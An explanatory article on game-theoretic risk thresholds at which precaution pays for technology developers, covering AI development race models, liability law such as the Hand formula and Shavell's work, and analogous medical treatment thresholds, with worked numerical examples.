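# Safety-regulation thresholds: how risky must a technology be before precaution pays for its developer?

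## What the threshold is and what it is for

A safety-regulation threshold is the level of risk at which the better way to develop a technology switches from fast to careful. The concept belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Researchers have worked it out mainly for artificial intelligence (AI), but the arithmetic applies to any technology where precautions slow a developer down and a large reward goes to whoever finishes first. The threshold matters to governments because, before writing a safety rule, they would like to know whether developers will take precautions without one, and how dangerous a technology has to be before they do.

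The simplest case has one developer. It can build carefully, which takes money and time, or skip the precautions and finish sooner, with some probability p (the risk probability) of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. Precautions aren't worth it to the developer when p is close to zero, but they are when p is close to one, because skipping them would almost certainly mean losing the whole project. The threshold is the value of p in between at which taking precautions becomes the better choice for the developer.

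### Expected payoff

To find out which course is better at a given p, compare their expected payoffs. An expected payoff is an average over everything that might happen: multiply each possible gain by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose that careful development earns 60 for certain, after costs, and that fast development earns 100 unless a disaster reduces it to nothing. With a risk probability of 0.3:

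- careful: 1 × 60 = 60
- fast: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70

Fast has the higher payoff. If the risk probability rises to 0.5, fast's payoff drops to 50 while careful's stays at 60, so careful now has the higher payoff. The *break-even risk* is the risk probability at which the two payoffs are equal.

This calculation treats a certain 70 and a 70% chance of 100 as equally good, which a large company with many projects might accept but a start-up with one product probably wouldn't. It also assumes that the developer can lose only its gains, so the worst possible result is zero. Damage to neighbours, customers or anyone else (*outside harm*) doesn't count unless somebody makes the developer pay for it. The break-even risk therefore describes the developer's finances rather than the safety of the technology.

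### "Individually rational" with rivals in the picture

For a developer on its own, "individually rational" means taking the course with the higher expected payoff. When there are rivals, it can mean either the best reply to what the others are doing or the behaviour that spreads when developers copy whoever earns more. The *best-reply threshold* is the risk probability above which a developer does best by being careful if all its rivals are careful. The *selection threshold* is the risk probability above which careful development spreads through imitation. The two can differ considerably, and an argument about whether companies "have an incentive" to be safe often goes wrong because one side has the best reply in mind and the other has imitation.

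The *collective threshold* is the level of risk above which developers as a group earn more if all are careful than if all are fast. Neither of the previous two numbers measures this. A technology is in the *dilemma zone* when the result of competition differs from what developers as a group would prefer.

Game theorists lay such situations out in a payoff table, with a row for each of a developer's options and a column for each of its rival's. The table below covers a single round of development, and its entries are the row developer's earnings. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used it for a game between human volunteers, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models.

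| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Fast** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The numbers follow from a simple rule in the race model that Han, Pereira and colleagues present in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round the market pays out an income, b, of 4, which the two developers split in proportion to their speed. A developer that skips precautions moves faster than a careful one by a speed factor, s, of 1.5, while a careful developer pays a safety cost, c, of 1. Two careful developers get 2 each and keep 1 after paying for precautions. A careful developer competing with a fast one gets only 1.6 and keeps 0.6.

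The lower entry in each column is larger, so within a round a developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Two fast developers also earn more than two careful ones, which makes this milder than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides end up worse off if both make the tempting choice. The only reason for caution is the chance, which the table leaves out, that a disaster will take away the accumulated gains, including any prize, B, for finishing first.

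So a judgement about a race needs a table for the whole race, with the risk of disaster already averaged in. The following one is invented, with numbers chosen to show how the different meanings of "rational" can disagree:

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50 | 0 |
| **Fast** | 45 | 20 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. Both developers being careful is an equilibrium, because one that switched to fast would drop from 50 to 45. Both being fast is also an equilibrium, because one that switched to careful would drop from 20 to 0. Both developers prefer the first equilibrium, but a developer that expects its rival to be fast does better by being fast too.

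Risk dominance is a way of choosing between two equilibria. The "risk" is that of being wrong about the rival, not the risk of a disaster. If a developer has no idea what its rival will do and gives each possibility a probability of one half, being careful earns it 25 on average and being fast earns it 32.5. Fast is therefore the risk-dominant choice in this table, even though careful is the best reply to a careful rival and both developers do best when both are careful.

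### Learning by imitation

The tie-breaking rule for people who know nothing about their rivals matters because it also predicts which behaviour spreads by copying. Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the field to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 analysis of contests between animals. In biology, a behaviour with a high payoff leads to more offspring, and the idea is that when a company's behaviour has a high payoff, other companies are more likely to imitate it.

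In the race model, a population of developers (Han, Pereira and colleagues use 100) meet each other in pairwise races. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, earnings make no difference and the probability is 50%. If the other developer earns 5 more, the probability is about 62% at β = 0.1 and over 99% at β = 1. Occasionally, a developer also tries a strategy at random.

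Under this process, with the payoffs in the invented table, an occasional fast developer in a careful population earns 45 against the others' 50 and will usually switch to being careful. Once a fifth of the population is fast, fast development earns as much as careful development, and beyond that point imitation favours it. In a fast population, careful developers have to grow to four fifths of the total before being careful earns more. Chance can carry a population over either barrier, but it does so far more often over the lower one, so the population spends most of its time fast. Han and colleagues note that in a large population the risk-dominant strategy is the more likely to take over, however strong selection is. The selection threshold is therefore a condition for risk dominance.

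I would treat this as a reasoned guess about competitive pressure rather than a description of an industry, because a hundred developers who meet at random and copy each other's habits are not much like a handful of firms with lawyers and strategy departments. The guess is useful mainly because it doesn't require anyone to trust a rival or calculate anything.

Developers can also change their behaviour during the race. Under *conditional safety*, a developer starts careful and then copies what its rival did in the previous round, like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two conditionally safe developers stay careful for the whole race. Against a rival that is always fast, a conditionally safe developer loses ground in the first round and then drops its precautions too, so the rival's advantage stops growing. The threat of retaliation gives the rival some reason to be careful,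 but only if enough of the race remains for retaliation to hurt and developers can see each other's precautions, which is often hard in real laboratories.

Fernández Domingos and Han add the reverse strategy, in which a developer starts fast and copies from then on. They calculate the equilibria of a game in which developers can follow any of four strategies: always careful, always fast, or one of the two copying rules. When the maximum risk of disaster is 10% or 60%, the equilibrium strategies are those that start fast, and developers who follow them never become careful with each other. When the risk is 90%, under the same rules, conditional safety is the only equilibrium.

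### Where the question comes from

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the race to build the first powerful AI as a game between several teams. Each team has some capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of precaution, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by taking less precaution, but this makes disaster more likely if it wins.

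Each team cuts its precautions a little at a time in response to the others, until they reach an equilibrium. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the equilibrium probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, and e, their enmity, runs from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). With μ and e both at 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, because teams that know how they compare can tell when cutting precautions would let them win.

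In that model, the teams choose the level of danger. Han and colleagues instead took the danger of skipping precautions as given, made precaution a yes-or-no choice in each round, and asked at which levels of danger a rule requiring it would help. If the risk is high enough, competition already favours careful developers and the rule changes nothing. If it is low enough, developers as a group earn more by going fast, and a rule that slows them down leaves them worse off. In a *short race*, where the final prize outweighs the income on the way, enforcing precautions is justified only in the dilemma zone between these two levels. In a *long race*, where the income outweighs the prize, they found that the dilemma can be reversed, with competition selecting careful development when the group would earn more from speed.

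That last result and the claim about destroying value both need a caveat, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. This measure leaves out harm to outsiders and any benefit to users that developers don't collect as income. In this model, "regulation would reduce welfare" means that regulation would reduce what developers earn.

### Precaution and acceptable risk

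The 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, places the work in a debate about whether to apply the precautionary principle to AI. The best-known wording of that principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Marine and Coastal Biodiversity* page reproduces. Under it, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Principle 15 does not specify how probable the damage has to be, and since the measures must be cost-effective, somebody still has to compare costs with risks.

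The comparison is most useful early in a technology's development, but that is also when it is hardest to make. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma (David Collingridge, 1980), which holds that a technology's effects are difficult to predict until it is well developed and widely adopted. Han also argues that data on a technology's risk are usually scarce at an early stage, so a regulator who penalises every omitted precaution is likely to suppress some harmless innovation too. A threshold helps because it depends on costs, speed and rewards, so a regulator can calculate it without knowing the risk. The regulator then needs to know only whether the risk is above or below it.

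The break-even risk is the level at which precautions start to be in the developer's own interest. Neither it nor any of the other thresholds is a limit on acceptable risk, which is the most that a regulator will tolerate on behalf of the people exposed. For serious harms, that limit is usually far lower than the break-even risk. Suppose a chemical process has a break-even risk of 30% and an actual risk of 5%. Its developer does best to skip the precautions, but a regulator who answers for the town next to the plant would presumably find 5% outrageous. In a case like this, the developer's own interest doesn't protect the town, so a rule is useful. At an actual risk of 40%, the developer would want the precautions even without a rule, provided it knew the risk and had no rivals pushing it to hurry.

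A regulator deciding about a particular technology first computes the thresholds for a developer alone and for developers in a race, then adjusts them for disasters that also ruin developers who took precautions and for rivals of unequal strength. The regulator next estimates the inputs, which are the speed gained by skipping precautions, the cost of precautions, and the value of the prize. The regulator can then try to judge from the available evidence whether the actual risk is above or below the thresholds, and check whether people and companies behave as assumed in the calculation. The last step is to decide whether to impose a rule, and which one.

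## Computing the break-even risk for a developer without rivals

The break-even risk of a developer without rivals depends on four amounts:

- V is what the technology is worth to a developer that builds it carefully, before subtracting the cost of precautions.
- K is the total cost of precautions, or the safety cost c added up over the whole project.
- g is the extra value of finishing sooner.
- L is the developer's liability, meaning what it has to pay other people after a disaster.

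Suppose for now that precautions remove the risk completely. Careful development then earns V − K. Fast development earns V + g if all goes well, which has probability 1 − p. With probability p there is a disaster, and the developer earns nothing and pays L. Careful development is therefore better when

V − K > (1 − p)(V + g) − pL

The right-hand side equals V + g − p(V + g + L). Cancelling V and rearranging gives

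p > (g + K)/(V + g + L)

The numerator is what the developer gains by skipping precautions if nothing goes wrong. The denominator is what a disaster costs a fast developer, which is everything it would have earned plus its liability.

If V = 100, K = 5 and g = 15, in millions of dollars, careful development earns 95 and fast development earns 115 when it succeeds, a difference of 20. With no liability, the break-even risk is 20/115, or 0.174. At a risk of 10%, fast development earns an average of 103.5, so the developer does better without the precautions. At 25%, it earns an average of only 86.25, so the developer does better with them. If a disaster would also cost the developer 400 in damages, the break-even risk falls to 20/515, or 0.039.

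In this example, most of the developer's incentive to skip precautions comes from the delay rather than the cost. If the same precautions caused no delay, g would be zero and the break-even risk without liability would be 5/100, or 0.05. Regulators may therefore improve safety more by making safety checks quicker than by making them cheaper.

A larger V makes a lone developer more cautious, since it has more to lose. With V = 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even risk without liability is about 2%. In practice g probably grows along with V, because each month of delay costs more when the product is more valuable, and if V, K and g all grow in proportion the threshold stays where it was. (Rivals can reverse the effect of a larger prize, because it is also a larger reward for finishing first.)

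### Precautions that leave some risk

Few precautions work perfectly. Call the probability of a disaster that remains after taking them the *residual risk*, q. Careful development now earns (1 − q)V − qL − K, and the condition becomes

p > (g + K + q(V + L))/(V + g + L)

With q = 0.02, the break-even risk rises from 0.174 to 0.191 without liability, and from 0.039 to 0.058 with a liability of 400. The proportional increase is much larger with liability because the careful developer may also have to pay the 400.

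Liability is still about as effective when measured by the reduction in risk that precautions achieve, p − q. Subtracting q from both sides shows that this reduction has to exceed (K + (1 − q)g)/(V + g + L), which is 0.171 without liability and 0.038 with it. These values are almost the same as the original thresholds, so when the residual risk is small, the simple formula gives a good estimate of how many percentage points of risk the precautions have to remove.

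### Counting harm to other people

Suppose a disaster would cause outside harm of 10,000. If nobody can make the developer pay for any of it, the developer's break-even risk is still 0.174. Counting the outside harm in full, by putting 10,000 in place of L, lowers the break-even risk to 20/10,115, or about 0.002. At any risk between 0.002 and 0.174, the developer gains by skipping precautions, but its victims lose more than it gains.

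The lower number is a *social threshold*, which, unlike the collective threshold, counts the victims' losses.

American courts have a similar rule for deciding negligence, which comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In 1944, a barge in New York harbour broke loose soon after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank. Tugs with pumps were close enough to keep it afloat, but the bargee had left the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because of the bargee's absence.

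Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). L here means the whole injury rather than the amount someone has to pay. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L, or equivalently if P is greater than B/L. With a burden of 20 and an injury of 10,000, this threshold is 0.002, the same as the social threshold to three decimal places. The exact values differ slightly because Hand's L leaves out the 115 that a fast developer would itself lose.

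Hand introduced the algebra tentatively, with the word "possibly", and put no numbers into it. He noted that a storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely, so the same precaution can be unnecessary on one day and obligatory on another. The court ruled only that, in a harbour that busy, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

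Under certain conditions, the law can make the break-even risk match Hand's formula. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared two rules. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes an accident pays for the damage however careful they were, while under *negligence* they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Shavell measured social welfare as the benefits of an activity minus the cost of accidents and the cost of preventing them. If injurers have to pay for every accident, their own net gain equals this measure, so the choice that is best for them is also best overall. In the example, strict liability makes L equal to 10,000 and lowers the private break-even risk to 0.002.

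A negligence rule can also get people to take precautions, but Shavell found that they still do too much of the risky activity. Careful drivers don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how far to drive. A developer's equivalent decision is whether to build the technology at all.

Suppose again that the residual risk is 2% and the outside harm is 10,000. Even careful development has an expected social value of 98 − 5 − 200 = −107, so the best choice is to build nothing. The break-even formula leaves out this option because it compares only two ways of building. Careful development is worth doing only if the residual risk is below about 0.9%. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay for the harm would drop the project. Under a negligence rule, it would take the precautions, expect to earn 93, and go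 ahead.

### Developers that cannot pay

All this assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied what happens when it can't. Somebody with $30,000 treats a possible bill of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets. Because the company can't lose more than it owns, it might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions in losses.

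In the break-even formula, L is therefore the legal liability or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. A company with 400 in assets that could cause 10,000 in damage has an L of 400. Its break-even risk is 0.039, about twenty times the social threshold, and doubling the damages awarded in court would not change it. A start-up with no assets except the project has a break-even risk of 0.174, the same as if there were no liability law.

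How much this weakens liability depends on the rule. In Shavell's model, injurers with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and those with more assets take gradually more care. Under negligence, injurers start to take the efficient level of care while their assets are still smaller than the harm they could do, because precautions remove their liability. Under strict liability, precautions only make liability less likely. With a residual risk of 2% and assets of 400, the developer in the example has a break-even risk of 0.058 under strict liability and 0.043 under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) qualifies this comparison, which depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money.

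Some evidence supports this effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper about insurance for advanced AI, cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of it. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem for small companies that sell automated legal advice, where a systematic error could affect thousands of users at once and cost them far more than the company owns. Such companies also limit their liability in their terms of service, and users who chose a cheap service can seldom afford to prove in court what went wrong. These obstacles lower L even for a wealthy company. If a developer expects to pay, on average, only a quarter of a bill of 400, L is 100 and its break-even risk is 0.093.

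Shavell explains why many developers won't buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take precautions. If the insurer can't see whether the developer takes them, the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured developer behaves as though L were zero. In the example, this raises the break-even risk from 0.039 to 0.174. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) compares these two remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*.

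### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors face a choice with the same structure when they must choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer published a formula for it in 1975. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list its assumptions: the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and the treatment has a drawback, such as a risk of complications, whether or not the patient is ill.

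Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. The benefit of treatment is how much better off a sick patient is with it than without it. The harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it than without it. Treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of illness is

1/(1 + benefit/harm)

To apply this to a developer, let "illness" mean that the technology will end in disaster if built fast, and let "treatment" mean taking precautions. Treating a healthy patient then means taking precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, which costs g + K, or 20. Treating a sick patient means earning 95 instead of nothing. The benefit is 4.75 times the harm, so the threshold is 1/5.75, or 0.174, the same as before because the two formulas are equivalent.

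The medical literature also covers the option of finding out more before deciding, which the simple formula leaves out. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat above the higher one, in both cases without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result could change the decision.

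Suppose the developer, with no liability, can pay 2 for a safety study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the technology is dangerous or harmless. If it acts on the result, its expected payoff is 109 − 35p. This beats going fast when p is above 7.5%, and beats taking precautions straight away when p is below 40%. The break-even risk of 17.4% lies inside this range, so a developer close to it earns more on average by running the study before choosing.

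Treatments can also fail, which is the medical version of residual risk. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to cover this. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider patients who are known to have a condition but may not suffer its consequences, such as people who have had one blood clot and might have another. Here the threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of the risk that treatment removes. If a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and halves the risk of another clot, it is worth taking when the risk without it is above 4%, if the patient thinks the drug's harm and a clot are equally bad. For a patient who thinks the drug's harm is twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 8%.

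If precautions halve the risk instead of removing it, the break-even risk in the example nearly doubles, from 0.174 to 0.308 without liability and from 0.039 to 0.075 with liability of 400. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same event twice, once in the probability and once in the value of the outcome. A developer could easily make this mistake by using its average yearly accident losses as L. That average already includes the probability of an accident, so multiplying it by p makes the danger look much smaller than it is.

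### Dislike of risk

So far the developer has cared only about its average payoff. Economists represent a dislike of risk with a utility function, which converts money into its value to the developer. With the square root, a common choice, the first 100 the developer earns raises its utility from 0 to 10, but the next 100 adds only about 4, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it.

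With square-root utility and no liability, careful development is worth √95, or 9.75, and fast development is worth (1 − p)√115, or 10.72(1 − p). These are equal when p is 0.091, about half the earlier figure of 0.174. The drop is smaller if the developer has other assets. A company with 400 in other assets has a break-even risk of 0.165, because this project is only a small part of its wealth.

Felder and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Risk Preferences*, reached the same conclusion about medicine: effective treatment protects against the worst outcome, so people who dislike risk should want it at a lower probability of illness. Krieger and Mayrhofer (2012), in *Patient Preferences and Treatment Thresholds under Diagnostic Risk*, tested this in a laboratory. The volunteers' average threshold for treatment was 29.3%, compared with 50% for someone who cared only about averages. Krieger and Mayrhofer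 attribute three quarters of the difference to ordinary risk aversion and the rest to prudence, here meaning a particular dislike of facing a second risk when already ill.

The rule has an exception when precautions are unreliable. Suppose a developer spends the last 5 it has in the bank on precautions and still faces a 40% risk of disaster. If disaster happens anyway, it has lost that 5 as well. A developer that cared only about its average payoff would take the precautions at risks above 52%, but a risk-averse one with square-root utility would take them only above 57%. Although risk aversion favours precautions that work, it can make a developer less willing to take expensive ones that often fail.

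### Are one probability and one loss enough?

A developer that cares only about averages and can pay its debts can use the average risk and the average loss, even though nobody knows p to three decimal places and real disasters come in many sizes. If the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, the developer should act as if it were 20%. Fast development is then worth 92 on average, less than the 95 from being careful. If half of all disasters cost outsiders nothing and the other half cost them 800, L is 400 and the threshold is still 0.039.

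The spread of losses does matter when assets are limited. A developer with assets of 400 pays nothing after half of those disasters and 400 after the others, an average of 200, so its break-even risk rises to 0.063. A developer's own calculation therefore understates rare and enormous losses the most, and replacing them with an average hides that understatement.

*Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* analyses doctors and patients who dislike not knowing the odds. When the probability of illness is unclear, they find testing more attractive if they would otherwise do nothing, and less attractive if they would otherwise treat. By the same reasoning, a developer with this dislike has an extra reason to investigate first if it is inclined to go fast, and an extra reason to take precautions without investigating if it is already inclined to be careful.

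Treating precaution as all or nothing can change the answer. In Shavell's model, injurers choose how much care to take, and the efficient amount is where a further dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected losses. Suppose that the risk is 10%, there is no liability, and a few basic measures cost 5 in money and time and cut the risk to 2%. Fast development is worth 103.5 to the developer, the full set of precautions 95, and the basic measures 107.8. Under the simple formula, the developer would skip all precautions, but it does best by taking the basic measures and skipping the rest. If 10,000 of outside harm is counted, however, the full set is by far the best of the three. A regulator should therefore calculate a threshold for each precaution separately, using the risk that remains after the cheaper ones.

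The social threshold should include benefits to outsiders as well as harm. Suppose the technology is worth 1,000 to its users, getting it sooner is worth another 150 to them, and a disaster would deprive them of both. The threshold is then 170/11,265, or 0.015. This is more than seven times the threshold calculated from harm alone, but still far below the developer's own 0.174. For a vaccine or a cheap source of clean energy, the value of speed to outsiders could be a large part of the calculation.

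Errors in the inputs matter only if they could change the decision. Gouvernet and colleagues accept that people are bad at judging probabilities and valuing outcomes, but they say Pauker and Kassirer's model lets users vary the inputs and see whether the conclusion changes. In the example without liability, if V ranges from 50 to 200 and g from 5 to 30, the break-even risk ranges from about 5% to 44%. A developer that puts its risk at 1% would go fast at any of these values, and one that puts it at 60% would take the precautions at all of them. Better estimates of V and g are worth getting only when the developer's risk falls within the break-even range.

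## Computing the thresholds when developers race for one prize

A lone developer that takes precautions still gets its product, but later and at a higher cost. In a race, the delay may let a rival take the prize first. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on what its rivals do, and a single break-even risk is not enough to determine it. In the race model of Han and colleagues, the collective, best-reply and selection thresholds are simple enough to calculate by hand.

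### The rules of the race

Two developers work towards the same goal. A careful developer reaches it in W rounds, while a fast one moves s times as quickly and takes W/s rounds. If W is 100 and s is 1.5, the fast developer finishes in about 67 rounds. The first to finish wins the prize B, and they split it equally if they tie. W can also be an average. In the version that Han (2023) summarises in *Evolutionary game theory*, another round follows each completed one with a fixed probability, and a probability of 99% gives an average of 100 rounds.

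As in the first section, developers split the market income b in proportion to their speed in every round, and careful ones pay the safety cost c. A developer's risk of losing everything in a disaster grows with the share of rounds in which it skips precautions. The probability is p if it skips them in every round and p/2 if it skips them in half of the rounds.

The model also includes a simple form of monitoring. In each round, with probability d, customers find out that a fast developer has skipped precautions and refuse its product. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and a rival that wasn't caught takes the whole market. Being caught doesn't slow the developer down or disqualify it from the prize.

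These rules give the following average earnings in a single round, for the developer in the row:

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | b/2 − c | (1 − d)b/(s + 1) + db − c |
| **Fast** | (1 − d)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − d²)b/2 |

In the bottom right entry, a fast developer escapes detection with probability 1 − d. It then gets half the market if its rival also escapes, and all of it if the rival is caught. Its average payoff is (1 − d) × [(1 − d)b/2 + db], which simplifies to (1 − d²)b/2.

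With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the entries match the single-round table in the first section. If d is 0.5, the careful developer earns 1.0 against a careful rival and 1.8 against a fast one, while the fast developer earns 1.2 and 1.5, respectively.

### From one round to the whole race

Han and colleagues compare strategies over a whole race by adding the prize and the risk of disaster, then dividing by the number of rounds. In the next table, m stands for the market earnings from the previous table. The first letter in brackets is the developer's own course (C for careful, F for fast) and the second is its rival's.

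| | Rival always careful | Rival always fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Always careful** | B/(2W) + m(CC) | m(CF) |
| **Always fast** | (1 − p)[sB/W + m(FC)] | (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + m(FF)] |

Two careful developers finish together after W rounds, so each gets half the prize, or B/(2W) per round. A careful developer with a fast rival gets no prize. A fast developer with a careful rival wins all of B in W/s rounds, or sB/W per round, as Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. The factor 1 − p is the probability that no disaster takes the earnings away.

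The third strategy is conditional safety, the tit-for-tat rule from the first section. Unless its rival is fast, it earns the same as always being careful. A race against a fast rival lasts W/s rounds, and the developers differ only in the first. That round has a weight of s/W in the average, and both developers are fast in the rest. The conditionally safe developer therefore earns

(s/W) × m(CF) + (1 − s/W) × m(FF)

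and its fast rival earns

(1 − p)[sB/W + (s/W) × m(FC) + (1 − s/W) × m(FF)]

The rival still takes the whole prize, because its half-step lead from the first round is never made up.

Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000 in their examples. With 100 rounds, a risk probability of 0.6, no detection and the other values as before, the average earnings per round are:

| | Rival always careful | Rival always fast | Rival conditionally safe |
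|---|---|---|---|
| **Always careful** | 51.0 | 0.6 | 51.0 |
| **Always fast** | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| **Conditionally safe** | 51.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |

Here, a developer with a careful rival can raise its earnings from 51 to 61 by going fast, even though it then has a 60% chance of losing everything. If both developers go fast, each earns 30.8. Conditional safety barely helps, because retaliation lowers the fast rival's earnings by 0.2 per round and doesn't affect the prize.

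### The three thresholds in a short race

In this short race, almost all the money in that table comes from the prize, which is worth 100 per round compared with a market income of 4. If we drop the market earnings, every remaining term is a multiple of B/W, so B/W cancels.

For the collective threshold, two careful developers have to earn more than two fast ones:

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/(2W)

which simplifies to **p > 1 − 1/s**. If everyone goes fast, the prize arrives s times sooner, and the developers keep it with probability 1 − p. The gain in speed has to outweigh that loss.

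Han and colleagues don't give the best-reply threshold, but it follows from the same table. A developer whose rival is careful does best by being careful too when

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/W

or **p > 1 − 1/(2s)**. The extra 2 is there because a developer that breaks ranks gets the whole prize instead of half.

For the selection threshold, the developer gives equal weight to a careful and a fast rival, which is the test for risk dominance. Adding up each row gives

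B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p) × [sB/W + sB/(2W)]

The bracket equals 3sB/(2W), so careful development spreads when **p > 1 − 1/(3s)**. Comparing conditional safety with always going fast gives the same threshold, because market earnings are too small to matter.

With s = 1.5 and market earnings ignored, the collective threshold is 0.33, the best-reply threshold 0.67 and the selection threshold 0.78. Including those earnings in the example with 100 rounds barely changes the thresholds, which become 0.34, 0.67 and 0.78.

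Neither the safety cost nor the detection probability appears in these formulas. A developer racing for a prize worth thousands of times the cost of a round's precautions won't change its strategy because those precautions become cheaper or because it might lose a round's income. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, in which a developer that is caught loses many rounds of income. The short-race thresholds stayed the same, since the developer could still win the prize.

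Only the speed factor is left:

| Speed factor s | Collective threshold | Best-reply threshold | Selection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

In the top row, precautions slow a developer down by only a tenth. The pair would want them once the risk reaches 9%, but competition doesn't select them until it reaches 70%. As the delay shrinks, developers as a group benefit less from speed, but the pressure to skip precautions hardly falls because even a tiny lead wins the entire prize.

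### What a rule does at each level of risk

The collective and selection thresholds divide the range of risk into three zones, which Han and colleagues call the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones.

In the innovation zone, where p is below 1 − 1/s, developers go fast and earn more as a group by doing so. In the 100-round example with a 10% risk, two fast developers each earn 69.3 per round, while two careful ones each earn 51. A rule that enforced precautions would reduce developers' earnings by about a quarter.

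In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds, developers go fast although they would all earn more if they were all careful. At a risk of 60%, an enforced safety rule raises their earnings from 30.8 to 51.

In the compliance zone, where p is above 1 − 1/(3s), competition already favours precautions. At a risk of 90%, two fast developers would earn only 7.7 each. A rule would require what most developers already do, although Han and colleagues think some encouragement could still help if developers are unsure what works and are slow to copy whoever earns more.

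The simulations match the algebra. With 100 developers and s = 1.5, the population spends most of its time playing the fast strategy when the risk is 60%, and mostly plays the careful or conditionally safe strategies when the risk is 90%.

The best-reply threshold splits the dilemma zone into two parts that call for different remedies. Between 0.33 and 0.67, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a developer gains by going fast even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. A promise by the rival won't change the developer's choice, so a rule must include penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer would be careful if it could count on its rival to be careful too, so inspections that let each side see the other's precautions might be enough.

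Trust can remain a problem in the compliance zone. A careful developer gets no prize against a fast rival, so in a short race going fast is the better reply at almost any risk below 100%. An industry where everybody already skips precautions could therefore stay that way for some time at a risk of 85%, even though in the model developers are careful most of the time in the long run. A temporary rule may be worth having if a regulator can't wait that long.

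The speed factor also moves a technology between zones. At a risk of 75%, competition selects precautions when s = 1.1, the technology is in the dilemma zone when s = 1.5, and developers as a group prefer to go fast when s = 5. The dilemma zone is 2/(3s) wide, so it covers more than half the range of risk when s = 1.1 but only 13 percentage points when s = 5.

These results depend partly on what happens to the prize after a disaster. In the model, a fast developer's disaster destroys the prize, so a careful rival gets nothing. Suppose instead that the prize goes to whoever is left, and that two fast developers have disasters independently of each other. With s = 1.5, the collective threshold rises to 0.58, because two fast developers now rarely lose the prize altogether. The point where careful developers out-earn fast ones in an evenly mixed population falls to 0.59, so the dilemma zone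 almost disappears. Before relying on the published thresholds, a regulator should ask whether a failed leader would leave the market open to a slower rival or ruin it for everyone.

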